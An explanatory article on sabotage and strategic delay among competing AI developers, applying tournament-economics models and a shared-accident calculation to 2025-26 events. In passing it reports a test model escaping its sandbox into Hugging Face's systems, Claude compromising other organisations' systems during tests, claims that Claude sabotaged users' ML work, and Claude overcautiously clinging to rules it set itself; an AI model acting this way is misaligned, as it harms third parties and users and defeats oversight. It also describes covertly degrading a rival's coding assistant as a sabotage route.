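# Sabotage and strategic delay between competing AI developers

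## What counts as sabotage and as strategic delay

A small group of companies, most of them in the United States and China, builds the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. They compete for customers, investors, staff and technical leadership, but a serious accident caused by one company's model would also harm its competitors and everyone else. A developer can compete by trying to build better models sooner. It can also damage a rival's work, which is sabotage, or hold back a model that is ready because waiting improves its position against rivals, which is strategic delay. Both are hard to recognise from outside. In 2025 and 2026, journalists, critics and customers used the word "sabotage" for a hostile takeover bid, limits on a commercial model and disappointing code. Developers also had several reasons other than rivalry for holding models back.

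### The contest between developers

In economics, a contest is a competition in which each side spends resources it cannot get back to win a prize. *Sabotage in Contests* (Chowdhury and Gürtler, 2015), a survey of the economic literature, includes patent races, wars and promotion tournaments among its examples. AI development also fits this definition, since developers cannot recover the computing time they spend training a model, whether or not it turns out to be the best. Losers usually get something too, so contestants care about the prize gap, the difference in value between winning and losing.

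In *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, the journalist Madhumita Murgia describes OpenAI and Anthropic as the two top contenders. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and the two firms have since competed for talent, public favour and sales of ChatGPT and Claude. Google and Elon Musk's company xAI build rival models. In *China's AI runs on American chips*, 80,000 Hours lists the Chinese developers as the technology giants Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance and smaller firms such as DeepSeek and Zhipu. The best Chinese models score about as well on tests as American models did six and a half months earlier, although the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China.

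The size of the prize gap depends on what the prize is. If it is revenue, a company in second place can still earn a great deal, and even distant followers stay in the market. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. Some participants have a much larger prize in mind, which is being first to reach artificial superintelligence, a system far more able than any human. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race in which all parties place enormous value on getting there first would probably shorten the time available for safety research and draw resources away from it. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, has argued that the American lead over China is so short that every month counts. His argument holds only if the prize goes to whoever arrives first, because a six-month lead in an ordinary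 market helps but is rarely decisive.

Capability is what a model can do, such as write software, find security flaws or carry out research. Safety-relevant work is the research, testing and safeguards that lower the chance that an AI system causes serious harm. A safeguard limits what a released model will do for its users. For example, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 blocks requests to write code that exploits security holes, as Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes. Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) divides the field a little differently, into safety progress (the ability to develop new capabilities safely), risk evaluation (the ability to track and forecast how dangerous a given development is) and capability restraint (the ability to hold development back when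 safety requires it). A rival can damage the research behind the first two much as it can damage any other research. Restraint is a decision about pace, and a rival affects it mainly by giving a developer reasons to hurry.

### Sabotage and its neighbours

Chowdhury and Gürtler define sabotage as a deliberate and costly act that damages a rival's likelihood of winning. The definition comes from labour economics, where Edward Lazear in 1989 applied the term to costly actions by which one worker reduces another's output. They also connect it with what industrial economists call raising rivals' costs. Because the contestants' chances of winning add up to one, lowering a rival's chance raises somebody else's. A contestant can therefore make the same gain through effort or sabotage, and telling them apart requires looking at what the act did to the rival's work. For example, in the 1890s the owner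 of the National Cash Register Company employed salesmen who sold nothing. They followed other firms' salesmen from shop to shop and talked customers into cancelling the orders they had just placed.

The survey defines sabotage broadly, however, and includes unflattering advertisements and the Watergate break-in. A narrower definition is more useful for AI developers: sabotage is a deliberate act that uses the saboteur's own resources and lowers a rival's chance of winning by damaging the rival's work, rather than by improving one's own. An advertisement about a competitor's weak points may reduce its sales, but it isn't sabotage under this definition because it doesn't damage the competitor's research.

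Sabotage does not have to be illegal. Chowdhury and Gurtler's *Sabotage in Contests*, an earlier version of the survey, describes sabotage as "often" illegal, and the later version also allows for legal means. Hard competition can hurt a rival badly without being sabotage. A developer that releases a better model, cuts its prices or hires away a competitor's best engineers to work on its own products leaves the competitor worse off by improving its own position. Hiring the same engineers only to keep them idle would be different, because it would hurt the competitor without improving the developer's own products.

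The boundary between sabotage and refusal to deal is the hardest of these to draw, because it depends on the supplier's motive, which outsiders will seldom know. A supplier that openly declines to serve a competitor leaves it free to look elsewhere, whereas one that secretly delivers a worse product lets the competitor go on relying on it. Anthropic's programming interface openly refuses to deal when it ends requests that could help to develop competing AI models with a refusal marked as such, according to the German site KIberblick's *Claude als Saboteur?* (2026). Yet Chowdhury and Gurtler count denying a rival access to resources as a means of sabotage, and they are right that openness alone does not settle the question. A refusal meets the definition if the supplier gives up a profitable customer and gains nothing except the damage to that customer's work, but not if the supplier is protecting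 its technology or fears misuse.

Punishment can also be hard to distinguish from sabotage. A punisher responds to a broken rule and need not expect any material benefit, while a saboteur acts for gain. Chowdhury and Gürtler add that when a powerful party bends a subjective rule in its own favour, the two become indistinguishable. Their warning applies to a developer that writes its own terms of use and then cuts off a competitor for breaking them.

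Espionage takes information but leaves the victim's copy intact. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's AI War With OpenAI Explained As Rift Intensifies*, xAI accused OpenAI in 2025 of inducing xAI employees to hand over source code and other trade secrets. OpenAI called the accusations baseless and asked the court to dismiss them. Even if the accusations were true, xAI's code would still have worked. Distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, with or without permission, also leaves the original model intact. The original developer may lose its lead, but the damage comes from a competitor improving its own model.

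Accidental damage lacks the intention that sabotage requires. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI model under test broke out of its sandbox, a closed environment for experiments, and got into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Ross McKerchar, writing for the security company Sophos, saw this more as a failure of containment than as the work of an attacker. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which Claude had compromised the real systems of other organisations. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that in one of them, a faulty configuration had left a third party's test environment open to the internet. All of these incidents caused real harm, but there is no sign that OpenAI or Anthropic wanted it.

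### Strategic delay and other reasons to wait

Strategic delay means that a developer holds back a model or result that is ready to release because waiting improves its position against rivals. Outsiders usually can't observe whether the model or result was ready, or why the developer held it back.

Waiting can help the leader in a race, partly because followers learn from what the leader releases. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American models closely. Suppose that access to these models gives them six months of progress. If American companies held each new model for an extra six months to test its safety, their competitors would lose about six months of newer models to learn from, and the true gap might stay the same or even widen.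 A developer could therefore gain a strategic advantage from a delay it chose for other reasons, so evidence that a delay helped a developer is not enough to show that the delay was strategic.

In pacing, by contrast, each competitor advances more slowly than it could, on condition that the others do the same. ChinaTalk points out that holding back finished models is not pacing, because it does not slow the growth of capability inside the companies. A clear example of pacing is the proposal that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made on 22 November 2026. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*, he suggested common limits on model development that companies would commit not to cross until they had reached a concrete milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour.

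Developers also say they delay work for safety reasons. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company was postponing the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks to strengthen safeguards, while continuing smaller-scale research. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) notes that the announcement came eleven days after the company's stock market listing, which gives sceptics a reason to question the stated motive. Whatever the motive, this was not strategic delay, because there was no finished model to hold back.

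A shortage of computing power can look like strategic delay from the outside. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it had trained Mythos, a model well ahead of its existing ones, but did not release it. Fortune (2026) noted that Mythos was also larger and more expensive to run, while the company was suffering outages and imposing stricter usage limits at peak hours. If a company lacks the computing power to serve a model to the public, the model is ready only in a narrow sense. The simplest explanation for a delay is that the model performs badly and so is not ready, which a company has little reason to advertise. Axios reports that by September 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic were slowing some releases or giving models to selected partners first. Each such case needs its own examination before anyone can call it strategic.

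### Four routes to a rival's safety work

Chowdhury and Gurtler name three means of sabotage: making a rival's efforts less effective, raising the cost of those efforts, and denying the rival resources. Each of these can harm safety-relevant work, and so can competition itself.

Direct damage is the most familiar form of sabotage. An intruder might delete the results of safety tests, or alter the data so that a dangerous model appears harmless. Altering the data is worse, because the victim will notice a missing file sooner than an altered one.

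A developer can harm a rival by degrading a product the rival uses. AI researchers often rely on a competitor's models to write code and run experiments. If the competitor quietly lowers the quality of the models' work, experiments can fail for no visible reason or appear to succeed when they have not.

Lost access is easier to detect. When a supplier closes an account or withholds a model, the research team knows what it has lost and can look for a replacement, though the replacement may be worse.

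A developer can pressure a rival to hurry without any contact with the rival's work. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes how one company's announcement of a breakthrough pushes competitors to respond with their own releases, often at the expense of planned safety evaluations. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if development goes twice as fast, each generation of models is available for safety research for only half as long before the next one replaces it. A race also gives developers reason to move staff from safety to capability. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some behavioural support, since participants who had fallen behind showed a stronger tendency to choose the unsafe option, but they were playing a simplified game. Murgia reports that Anthropic cited pressure from competitors as one of its reasons for weakening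 its pledge to withhold models without adequate safety measures.

Most pressure to hurry is a by-product of ordinary competition. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, describes a race for strategic or economic advantage that raises the risk of unsafe releases, even if no developer intends to undermine a rival's safety work. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) also describes the danger of a race to the bottom "whether deliberate or not". The pressure would become sabotage if, for example, a developer announced a model it did not have in order to make a competitor skip its tests.

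Harming a competitor's safety work lowers its chance of winning only if the competitor needs that work in order to proceed, for example because it will not release a model that it has not tested. Otherwise, the competitor may well skip its tests and get to market sooner with a more dangerous model.

### Work that serves both safety and capability

Safety and capability overlap as targets because in practice they share staff, computers and software, and often the research itself. *Against racing to AGI* notes that much safety research consists of evaluating the risks of AI models, which requires capable models. Interpretability research, which tries to work out how a model's internal processes produce its answers, may help detect dangerous behaviour and may also show engineers how to build a better model.

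When Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November 2026, it said that it had limited the model's progress in the skills that could most directly speed up AI development, such as designing language models and optimising the low-level code that runs on AI chips. According to KIberblick, the company expressly excluded interpretability research from these limits. But Anthropic concedes in its technical documentation that harmless machine-learning work can trigger the separate filter against developing competing models, and KIberblick concludes that it remains unclear exactly where the company draws the line. The earlier restrictions on Claude Fable 5 had provoked the same complaint in stronger terms. Nathan Lambert, a researcher on openly available models, told his readers that they marked Anthropic as "anti-science, and therefore anti-progress and anti-safety" (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

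Lambert's conclusion goes further than his evidence, since a limit on research tools does not show hostility to safety. But his complaint has a sound basis. A safety researcher running an experiment needs efficient code just as an engineer building a competing product does, so a restriction aimed at the engineer will also affect the researcher. Conversely, an attack on a company's testing team can delay the release of its next model.

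### What counts as evidence

Sources for claims about sabotage vary widely in reliability. A firm's own admission is good evidence of what it did, especially if the admission is embarrassing, but much weaker evidence of why. A court finding is good evidence because both sides have had the chance to contest the facts. An allegation shows only that someone made it. For example, indy100's *OpenAI takes a swipe at Musk for his 'relentless' campaign against them* reports that OpenAI's lawyers, who were opposing Musk in a lawsuit, accused him in April 2025 of acting "to slow OpenAI's progress", partly through what they called a sham bid of $97.4 billion for the company. A theoretical model predicts what a developer would do under the assumed incentives, but it cannot show that any developer did it.

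A single event can involve several of these grades. Anthropic itself announced the limits on Fable 5.2, so their existence is not in dispute. METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, tested an earlier version that was stronger at AI research than the public release. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) finds it plausible that Anthropic deliberately weakened the model to stay below a threshold in its own safety policy. He may be right, but he is speculating about the motive.

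The accusations closest to sabotage of research came in the last week of November 2026, when users claimed that Claude was deliberately spoiling their machine-learning projects. Anthropic denied having trained it to do so, as Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Denies Claims That Claude is Trained To Sabotage Work* (2026) reported. Edwin Arbus, the employee who responded for the company, thought that many of the reports reflected excessive caution, with Claude sticking too rigidly to rules it had set itself during long tasks. He admitted that hidden safeguards had affected some research on language models for two days in June, and called this a mistake. KIberblick found no independent investigation of the November claims, and some of the accusers had relied on a competing model to judge Claude's work. The deliberate sabotage therefore remains an allegation, and neither it nor the admitted June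 safeguards prove that Anthropic set out to damage another developer's safety research.

As of early December 2026, no public admission or court finding appears to have established that one AI developer deliberately damaged another's safety research. It is unclear how reassuring this is, because saboteurs put part of their effort into concealment. Chowdhury and Gürtler found that there were hardly any field studies of sabotage outside sport because so few acts of it are ever recorded.

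## When damaging a rival pays

Because sabotage is rarely discovered, economists have mostly used theoretical models to study when a contestant would want to commit it. They usually start from the rank-order tournament, a contest in which prizes depend only on the order of finish. Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, showed that paying workers by rank can produce the same efficient effort as paying them for output, as long as they are indifferent to risk. Lazear (1989), in *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics*, described a drawback of paying by rank, which is that the temptation to sabotage a colleague grows with the difference between the winner's and the loser's pay.

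### A tournament with two developers

Suppose that two developers, 1 and 2, compete for a single prize. Each chooses how much effort (e) to put into its own work and how much sabotage (s) to commit against the other. Developer 1's output is its own effort, minus the damage that developer 2 does, plus luck (ε), such as an experiment that happens to work:

q₁ = e₁ − s₂ + ε₁

Developer 2's output follows the same rule. Developer 1 wins if q₁ is greater than q₂, which is the same as

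ε₂ − ε₁ < (e₁ + s₁) − (e₂ + s₂)

Effort and sabotage enter this condition in the same way. A unit of damage to the rival therefore improves developer 1's chances exactly as much as a unit of its own progress, and the two differ only in cost.

When the developers are otherwise level, one more unit of either raises the chance of winning by roughly g, the density of relative luck (ε₂ − ε₁) at zero. This number measures how often luck leaves the two sides almost tied. It is high when luck matters little, because small advantages then decide the outcome, and low when luck swings widely. Multiplying g by the prize gap gives the expected gain from one more unit. A developer keeps adding effort until the cost of the last unit (the marginal cost) has risen to that gain, and it does the same with sabotage. If both developers face the same costs, they make the same choices in equilibrium, the situation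 in which neither can gain by changing its own choice alone:

marginal cost of effort = marginal cost of sabotage = prize gap × g

For example, suppose effort costs e²/2 and sabotage costs 2s², so the marginal costs are e and 4s. With a prize gap of 10 and a density of 0.1, the marginal gain from either is 1, so each developer chooses e = 1 and s = 0.25. Each developer's effort adds 1 to its output, and its rival's sabotage removes 0.25. Because both sabotage equally, each still wins half the time, but each has spent 0.125 on sabotage. Both would be better off if neither could sabotage, but neither gains by stopping alone.

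If the prize gap doubles to 20, effort doubles to 2 and sabotage doubles to 0.5. A larger prize therefore increases honest work and sabotage in the same proportion here. A government that promised the winner of an AI race a larger reward would get more research and more sabotage.

This proportional growth depends on the first unit of sabotage costing almost nothing, which is unrealistic for firms that a rival can sue. Suppose each unit of sabotage also brings a one-in-ten chance of a penalty of 10, an expected cost of 1. The marginal cost of sabotage is then 1 + 4s. At a prize gap of 10, the gain of 1 only just covers the expected penalty on the first unit, so sabotage drops to zero while effort stays at 1. At a gap of 20, sabotage rises to 0.25. A penalty that deters a developer expecting to win market share could therefore fail to deter one expecting to win superintelligence, because the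 second developer believes the prize is much larger.

### More rivals, less sabotage

When three or more developers compete, one that improves its own model gains on every rival, but one that damages a rival's work gains only on that rival, and the others benefit without taking part. Konrad (2000), in *Sabotage in Rent-Seeking Contests*, concluded from this effect that sabotage is a "small number" phenomenon. He studied lobbying, where contestants spend money to win a favour from government, but the reasoning carries over to other contests.

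Münster (2006), in *Selection Tournaments, Sabotage, and Participation*, derived how quickly the incentive to sabotage fades as the number of contestants grows. With n equally placed contestants, the marginal cost of effort still equals the prize gap times g, where g is again what one more unit of effort adds to the chance of winning. The marginal cost of a contestant's total sabotage equals that amount divided by n − 1. In the example above, with a prize gap of 10 and no penalty, suppose a third developer joins. If good and bad luck are equally likely, effort stays at 1, but each developer's total sabotage halves to 0.125, split between two rivals. With five developers and luck that follows a bell curve, effort is about 0.82, less than a fifth below its level with two developers, and each developer's total sabotage is about 0.05, roughly four fifths lower.

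Whether this is reassuring about AI depends on how many developers have a real chance of winning the prize. If only OpenAI and Anthropic do, the two-developer result applies more closely, even if many other companies build models. If Google, xAI and the leading Chinese firms also have a real chance, an attack on one of them helps the attacker much less. Attacking a rival also helps less when there is another rival the attacker cannot sabotage. Chowdhury and Gürtler describe this effect in firms that consider outside candidates for a promotion. Employees can undermine their colleagues but not the outsider, so they put relatively more into their own work. Similarly, an American developer worried about a Chinese competitor it cannot sabotage has less to gain from damaging another American developer.

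But having many competitors offers little protection against sabotage when a single act harms every rival. Chowdhury and Gürtler note that when sabotage reduces the output of all opponents, nobody else gets a free benefit from it. A developer whose models many competitors use for their research could do this by lowering the quality of service to all of them at once.

### Which rival, and which part of it

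A developer that faces one strong rival and one weak one gains more by sabotaging the strong one. The developer will probably beat the weak rival without help, and damaging it seldom changes the result because the strong rival would usually have won anyway. Münster proved that, when each attack subtracts a separate amount from the victim's output, contestants sabotage a rival with higher expected output at least as much as one with lower expected output.

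This evens out the contest completely if each unit of sabotage does the same damage, a saboteur's costs depend only on its total sabotage, and every contestant attacks every rival. All contestants then have the same chance of winning, whatever their ability. In one of Münster's examples, the chances can be equal even when one contestant's costs are up to two and a half times those of the other two. If the differences are larger, the others stop attacking the weak, and a contestant far ahead can remain the favourite even though every rival attacks it. Ability can even become a disadvantage, since the best contestants may expect so much sabotage that they prefer not to compete. Leading AI developers seem unlikely to stay out for this reason, because they have already made large investments and earn revenue without finishing first.

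Chen (2003), in *Sabotage in Promotion Tournaments*, also found that more capable members of an organisation suffer more attacks. His model differs in that each further attack on the same victim does less damage, so rivals do not always attack the contestant with the highest expected output most. His model might better fit an AI company with good backups, because a second intrusion would do little more damage once the first had prompted the company to shut its systems.

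Münster found that contestants who are easier to damage have lower chances of winning, regardless of how well they work. A developer is easier to damage if it has weak security or runs its experiments on a competitor's models rather than only on its own.

Chowdhury and Gürtler model two competing teams and find that the best strategy can be to aim all sabotage at the weakest member of the other team. This holds if each member's extra effort yields less and less, and if the members' efforts are complements, meaning that each person's work is worth more when the others do theirs. A company that will not release a model until its safety team has tested it comes close to this case. If the safety team is small, losing a week of its time may delay the release by a week, however far ahead the capability researchers are. On this reasoning, a developer that commits to testing also makes its testers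 a more worthwhile target.

### When sabotage multiplies with effort

In the models above, sabotage mostly subtracts from output, as when an intruder deletes a trained AI model. A coding assistant that quietly works worse instead slows every project in which the victim uses it, so a more productive victim loses more in absolute terms. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Contests with multiplicative sabotage effect*, analysed two-player contests with this second kind of sabotage. They found that the more productive player does not necessarily suffer more attacks, and that sabotage can be heavier when the players are close in productivity.

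Suppose that two developers produce outputs of 60 and 40, and that each one's chance of winning equals its share of the total. If the stronger developer cuts its rival's output by 10 per cent, its chance rises from 60 to 62.5 per cent. If the weaker one does the same, its chance rises from 40 to about 42.6 per cent, so both have nearly the same reason to attack. With outputs of 90 and 10, the same 10 per cent cut gives either side only about one percentage point. In this model, sabotage helps the attacker most in a close race, and the stronger developer could be the attacker as well as the target.

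Under other assumptions, the familiar result holds and the weaker contestant sabotages more. Chowdhury and Gürtler discuss a two-player model in which effort and sabotage are substitutes, so a contestant who does less of one does more of the other. The abler contestant, who gets more out of effort, concentrates on it and leaves most of the sabotage to the weaker one. An AI developer that lacks the computing power to train better models might face this choice between effort and sabotage.

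Damaging a rival can also backfire by making the race closer. In a model by Matthias Kräkel that Chowdhury and Gürtler describe, two contestants first decide whether to help or sabotage each other and then choose their effort. Sabotage can leave them evenly matched, so that both have to work harder. A contestant may even prefer to help its opponent to make the outcome more predictable, which lets both save effort. Such help is hard to imagine between AI developers that believe the prize is enormous.

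### Contests in several stages

AI developers compete over successive generations of models. Gürtler and Münster (2010), in *Sabotage in dynamic tournaments*, studied how incentives for sabotage change when a contest has stages. In their model, three players compete over two rounds. In each round, a player can move one step forward at no cost and push one rival back a step at a small cost compared with the prize. Whoever is ahead after the second round wins, and a random draw breaks ties.

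Suppose one player enters the last round one step ahead of two rivals who are level. All three move forward and both rivals push the leader back, so the leader finishes behind them and is certain to lose. If two players share a one-step lead, they may push each other back while the third attacks one of them at random. The third player then wins half the time and each leader a quarter of the time. Rivals cannot overcome a lead of three steps, so nobody spends money on sabotage in that case.

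Players who start level can foresee all this. In the equilibrium that Gürtler and Münster emphasise, none of them moves forward in the first round, although moving is free, because the first to do so would become the target. The game also has an equilibrium in which all three move forward in the first round, but Gürtler and Münster find it less plausible because rivals would naturally attack whoever is ahead. When two players start one step ahead of the third, however, they may direct most of their early sabotage at the third player to remove it from the contest.

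A developer with a lead of a few months resembles the leader that rivals can still catch. Yet AI developers do not sit still to avoid attention, and the model's assumptions suggest why. In the model, an early lead earns nothing by itself, whereas a company with the best AI system this year gains customers and staff. Gürtler and Münster also assume that sabotage costs less than one eighteenth of the prize. If it costs more than a third, all players work in both rounds. Legal risk could raise the cost relative to the prize, though less so if the prize is superintelligence.

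In a weaker and more plausible version of the prediction, a developer that feared attack would have a reason to understate its progress, even while working at full speed. Ishida (2012), in *Dynamically Sabotage-Proof Tournaments*, compares the threat of sabotage to the ratchet effect, in which workers hold back because good results lead to harder conditions later.

### Where AI development departs from the models

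Most of these models have an organiser, such as an employer, who chooses the prizes and rules before the contestants act. No one has that position in AI. Chowdhury and Gürtler point out that wars have no organiser either, and that when firms lobby for a licence, the prize is the profit the licence brings. The gap between first and second place in AI likewise depends on customers, investors, governments and the technology itself, and none of these alone determines it.

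The models also assume that somebody always wins, which Chowdhury and Gürtler note need not be true in patent races. In AI, nobody may achieve superintelligence within the period that matters to the contestants, or several developers may reach a similar level. A developer that ruined a rival's experiments might then delay the rival without getting any closer to the prize. It would gain even less if the rival's safety research would have benefited everyone, a benefit economists call a positive externality. William Baumol made a similar point in 1992, arguing that when a firm sabotages a competitor's research and development, society can lose more than the competitor does. If the saboteur shares the risk of an accident, it has a selfish reason to care about part of that loss.

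The same literature also argues that sabotage can benefit society when the contestants' effort is itself wasteful, as in lobbying, because the fear of sabotage may discourage that effort. This is a weak argument for sabotaging AI developers, even for someone who thinks AI capabilities are advancing too fast. Konrad found that the possibility of sabotage can increase total spending in a lobbying contest, so it may not slow the contestants at all. Saboteurs also need not target capability research. If the safety team is the weakest part of a careful company, sabotage would destroy the work that someone worried about fast progress most wants to protect.

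### Remedies

Lazear's remedy was to shrink the pay gap between winners and losers. This makes winning matter less, which reduces both sabotage and effort. Halving the gap in the first example, from 10 to 5, reduces sabotage to 0.125 and effort to 0.5. An employer can decide whether the drop in sabotage is worth the lost effort. Liu and colleagues find that the best pay gap is smaller when sabotage is more effective and larger when it is harder to commit.

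Governments and large customers could narrow some of the gap by dividing contracts between several AI developers. This would not affect a prize that comes from the technology itself, such as being first to superintelligence. It could also redirect sabotage, as Hsueh finds that adding prizes to a tournament can shift sabotage towards weaker opponents. If a government chose four suppliers out of five, each developer would mainly need to avoid finishing last, and the easiest way might be to hold back the weakest competitor. A buyer could avoid this by accepting every developer that meets a fixed standard, because damaging a competitor would then not help anyone qualify.

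Penalties can reduce sabotage without reducing effort, and they don't require a contest designer because courts already impose some. Their effect depends on the chance of detection. In the earlier example, a one-in-ten chance of a penalty of 10 was just enough to stop sabotage. If the chance were one in a hundred, the penalty would have to be 100. A slightly worse answer from an AI model looks much like an ordinary error, so the chance of proving this kind of sabotage may well be low. Better records of what a supplier's system did, which an outside auditor could inspect, would raise that chance.

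An organiser can also take the prize away from a saboteur. Chowdhury and Gürtler describe an argument that giving it to another contestant discourages sabotage, because those who stay honest might still win if someone else is caught, and they would lose that chance by cheating. A public agency could write such a rule into its contracts, but it could not take back the knowledge or market position that a developer had gained in the meantime.

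Potential victims can make sabotage harder themselves. Lazear suggested keeping contestants apart, which for an AI developer means limiting who can reach its systems and not depending on a competitor's models for essential tests. Money spent on such defences does not fund research. Chowdhury and Gürtler cite a 2005 report to the FBI which found that American firms spent between 8 and 24 per cent of their information technology budgets on data security, though that covered threats of every kind.

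The threat of retaliation may also deter sabotage, provided that the contestants compete again and can tell who attacked them. AI developers compete again with each generation of models, but the victim of a subtle attack may not know who was responsible, or even that an attack took place. It could also mistake an accidental fault for an attack and retaliate against an innocent developer. Chowdhury and Gürtler warn that if the target of retaliation can retaliate in turn, the damage may escalate until everyone is worse off.

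## Why a shared accident risk changes the calculation

In the tournament models, damage to a rival matters only through its effect on the chance of winning. But damage to safety-relevant work may also hurt the saboteur, along with everyone else, if the rival wins anyway and its AI system then causes a serious accident. Economists have modelled how developers behave under such a shared hazard, where an accident harms all competitors regardless of who causes it. Most of these models concern the safety that developers choose for themselves, but a short calculation extends the idea to sabotage.

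### The break-even condition

Suppose that developers i and j compete for a prize worth V to i. Developer i wins with probability p, and otherwise j wins. Only the winner's AI system can cause a serious accident, with probability hᵢ if i wins and hⱼ if j wins. An accident destroys the prize and causes i a further loss of D, whichever developer wins. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) uses payoffs of this form in one version of its model. The paper does not study sabotage, so the calculation below is an illustration with invented numbers.

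Without sabotage, i can expect

p[(1 − hᵢ)V − hᵢD] − (1 − p)hⱼD

Now suppose that i damages j's safety work. This raises j's accident risk by d and, if it also slows j down, raises i's chance of winning by x. Subtracting the old payoff from the new one shows that the sabotage pays, before i counts the cost of carrying it out, if

x[(1 − hᵢ)V + (hⱼ − hᵢ)D] > (1 − p − x)dD

The left side is what i gains from a better chance of winning, and the right side is what i loses from extra accidents. That loss is the chance that j still wins, multiplied by the added risk and by the harm from an accident.

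For example, let the prize be 100, the chance of winning 0.5 and both accident risks 0.05. If the sabotage adds 0.02 to j's risk and 0.01 to i's chance of winning, the left side is 0.95 and the right side is 0.0098 × D, so the two are equal when D is about 97. Developer i gains from the sabotage only if it expects to lose less than about 97 from an accident, slightly less than the prize.

If i damages j's capability research instead, d is zero, so the right side is zero. If the accident risks are equal, D drops out of the left side too. The harm both developers would suffer in an accident, however large, then gives i no reason to spare j's capability research. Fear of an accident can even encourage an attack if i believes j's system is riskier, and developers are not impartial judges of whose system is safer. If i believes that j's risk is 0.10 rather than 0.05, and that the harm from an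 accident would be 1,000, slowing j is worth 1.45 instead of 0.95.

RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* reaches a similar conclusion about states competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people at most kinds of mental work. The prospect of a shared catastrophe partly deters a state from breaking an agreement in ways that add to the danger, but not from breaking it simply to build AGI first. The other side must therefore be able to detect breaches of that second kind.

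However, damaging a competitor's capability can also reduce safety. Jensen and colleagues find that when better performance makes a system much harder to keep safe, narrowing the gap between two competitors can lead both to cut corners. An attack that reduced a leader's advantage could therefore raise the accident risk even if it didn't affect anyone's safety team.

D also includes only the developer's own loss, which may be a small part of the total. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. *The Suicide Region* (Tan, 2025) argues that the race will stop only if developers bear the losses from ruin themselves, and derives how much private liability that would take. But making developers liable for their own accidents would do less to prevent sabotage, because the sabotaged rival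 would be the one to pay for its accidents. To deter sabotage, the law would have to make saboteurs pay for accidents they helped to cause.

### When the damage slows the rival

The example assumes that the same act of sabotage both slows the rival and makes its system more dangerous. In practice, it may do only one or the other. A rival that discovers the damage can stop and repair it, which delays the release but leaves the system about as safe as before. If the rival doesn't discover the damage, it releases a more dangerous system on schedule.

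The numbers in the example can represent a gamble between these outcomes. Suppose there is an even chance that j finds the damage and delays its release, which raises i's chance of winning by 0.02. Otherwise j notices nothing and j's accident risk rises by 0.04. The break-even D is then 95, almost the same as before. A saboteur that fears an accident is therefore better off if its victim finds the damage, preferably without identifying who caused it.

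The break-even point moves a long way when the assumptions change:

| Change to the first example | Sabotage pays if D is below |
|---|---|
| None | 97 |
| The damage slows the rival half as much (x = 0.005) | 48 |
| The rival releases anyway (x = 0) | 0 |
| The rival repairs nine tenths of the added risk (d = 0.002) | 969 |
| The saboteur starts far behind (p = 0.2) | 60 |
| The saboteur starts far ahead (p = 0.8) | 250 |

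Sabotaging a rival's safety work delays the rival if its own policy, a regulator or a large customer requires it to restore that work before release. If the rival releases anyway, the delay x is zero. If it also skips its remaining tests and releases sooner, x is negative, and the saboteur faces both an earlier rival release and a greater shared risk. The shared risk therefore does little to protect a careful developer from sabotage, since that developer will lose time and remove most of the added danger. A careless developer's safety work is a much less attractive target.

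Outsiders may find it hard to tell whether a rival will keep its safety commitments under pressure. A company can promise to test every model and then give way to competitive pressure, as Anthropic did when it weakened its safety pledge. A saboteur that relied on that promise might make its rival more dangerous without slowing it.

In the last two rows of the table, the leader is far ahead and worries less about its rival's safety because the rival seldom wins. But slowing a weak rival also raises the leader's chance of winning by less than slowing a strong one would. The table does not reflect this because it holds the gain fixed at 0.01.

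### The safety tax

Whether a developer repairs its safety work or abandons it depends partly on the size of the "safety tax". Jensen and colleagues, who credit the term to Paul Christiano, use it for what a developer gives up by deploying a system aligned with human values instead of an equivalent one that is not. The tax can be in money, computing power, performance or time. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* assumes that it is substantial, because building AGI without regard for safety is faster and easier. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a company that delays a release for more testing and risks losing market share to less cautious competitors.

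A developer may have some choice about where to get the computing power for extra safety research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares taking it from capability research, which delays new models, with taking it from customers, which reduces the service they receive but leaves release dates unchanged. In Gan's main scenario, taking it from customers and doing most of the extra safety research early lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent. A developer worried about its place in the race might prefer this option, as long as it can tolerate disappointing its customers.

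The tax can also be close to zero or negative. Jensen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which few people would buy unless they were both capable and safe. In such a market, damaging a rival's safety work makes its product less competitive, so the rival has to repair the damage. If customers can't judge safety or don't care about it, a rival that loses its safety research may go without it.

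### How a race wears down safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents an early model of how developers trade safety for speed in a race. In it, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so every precaution slows a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

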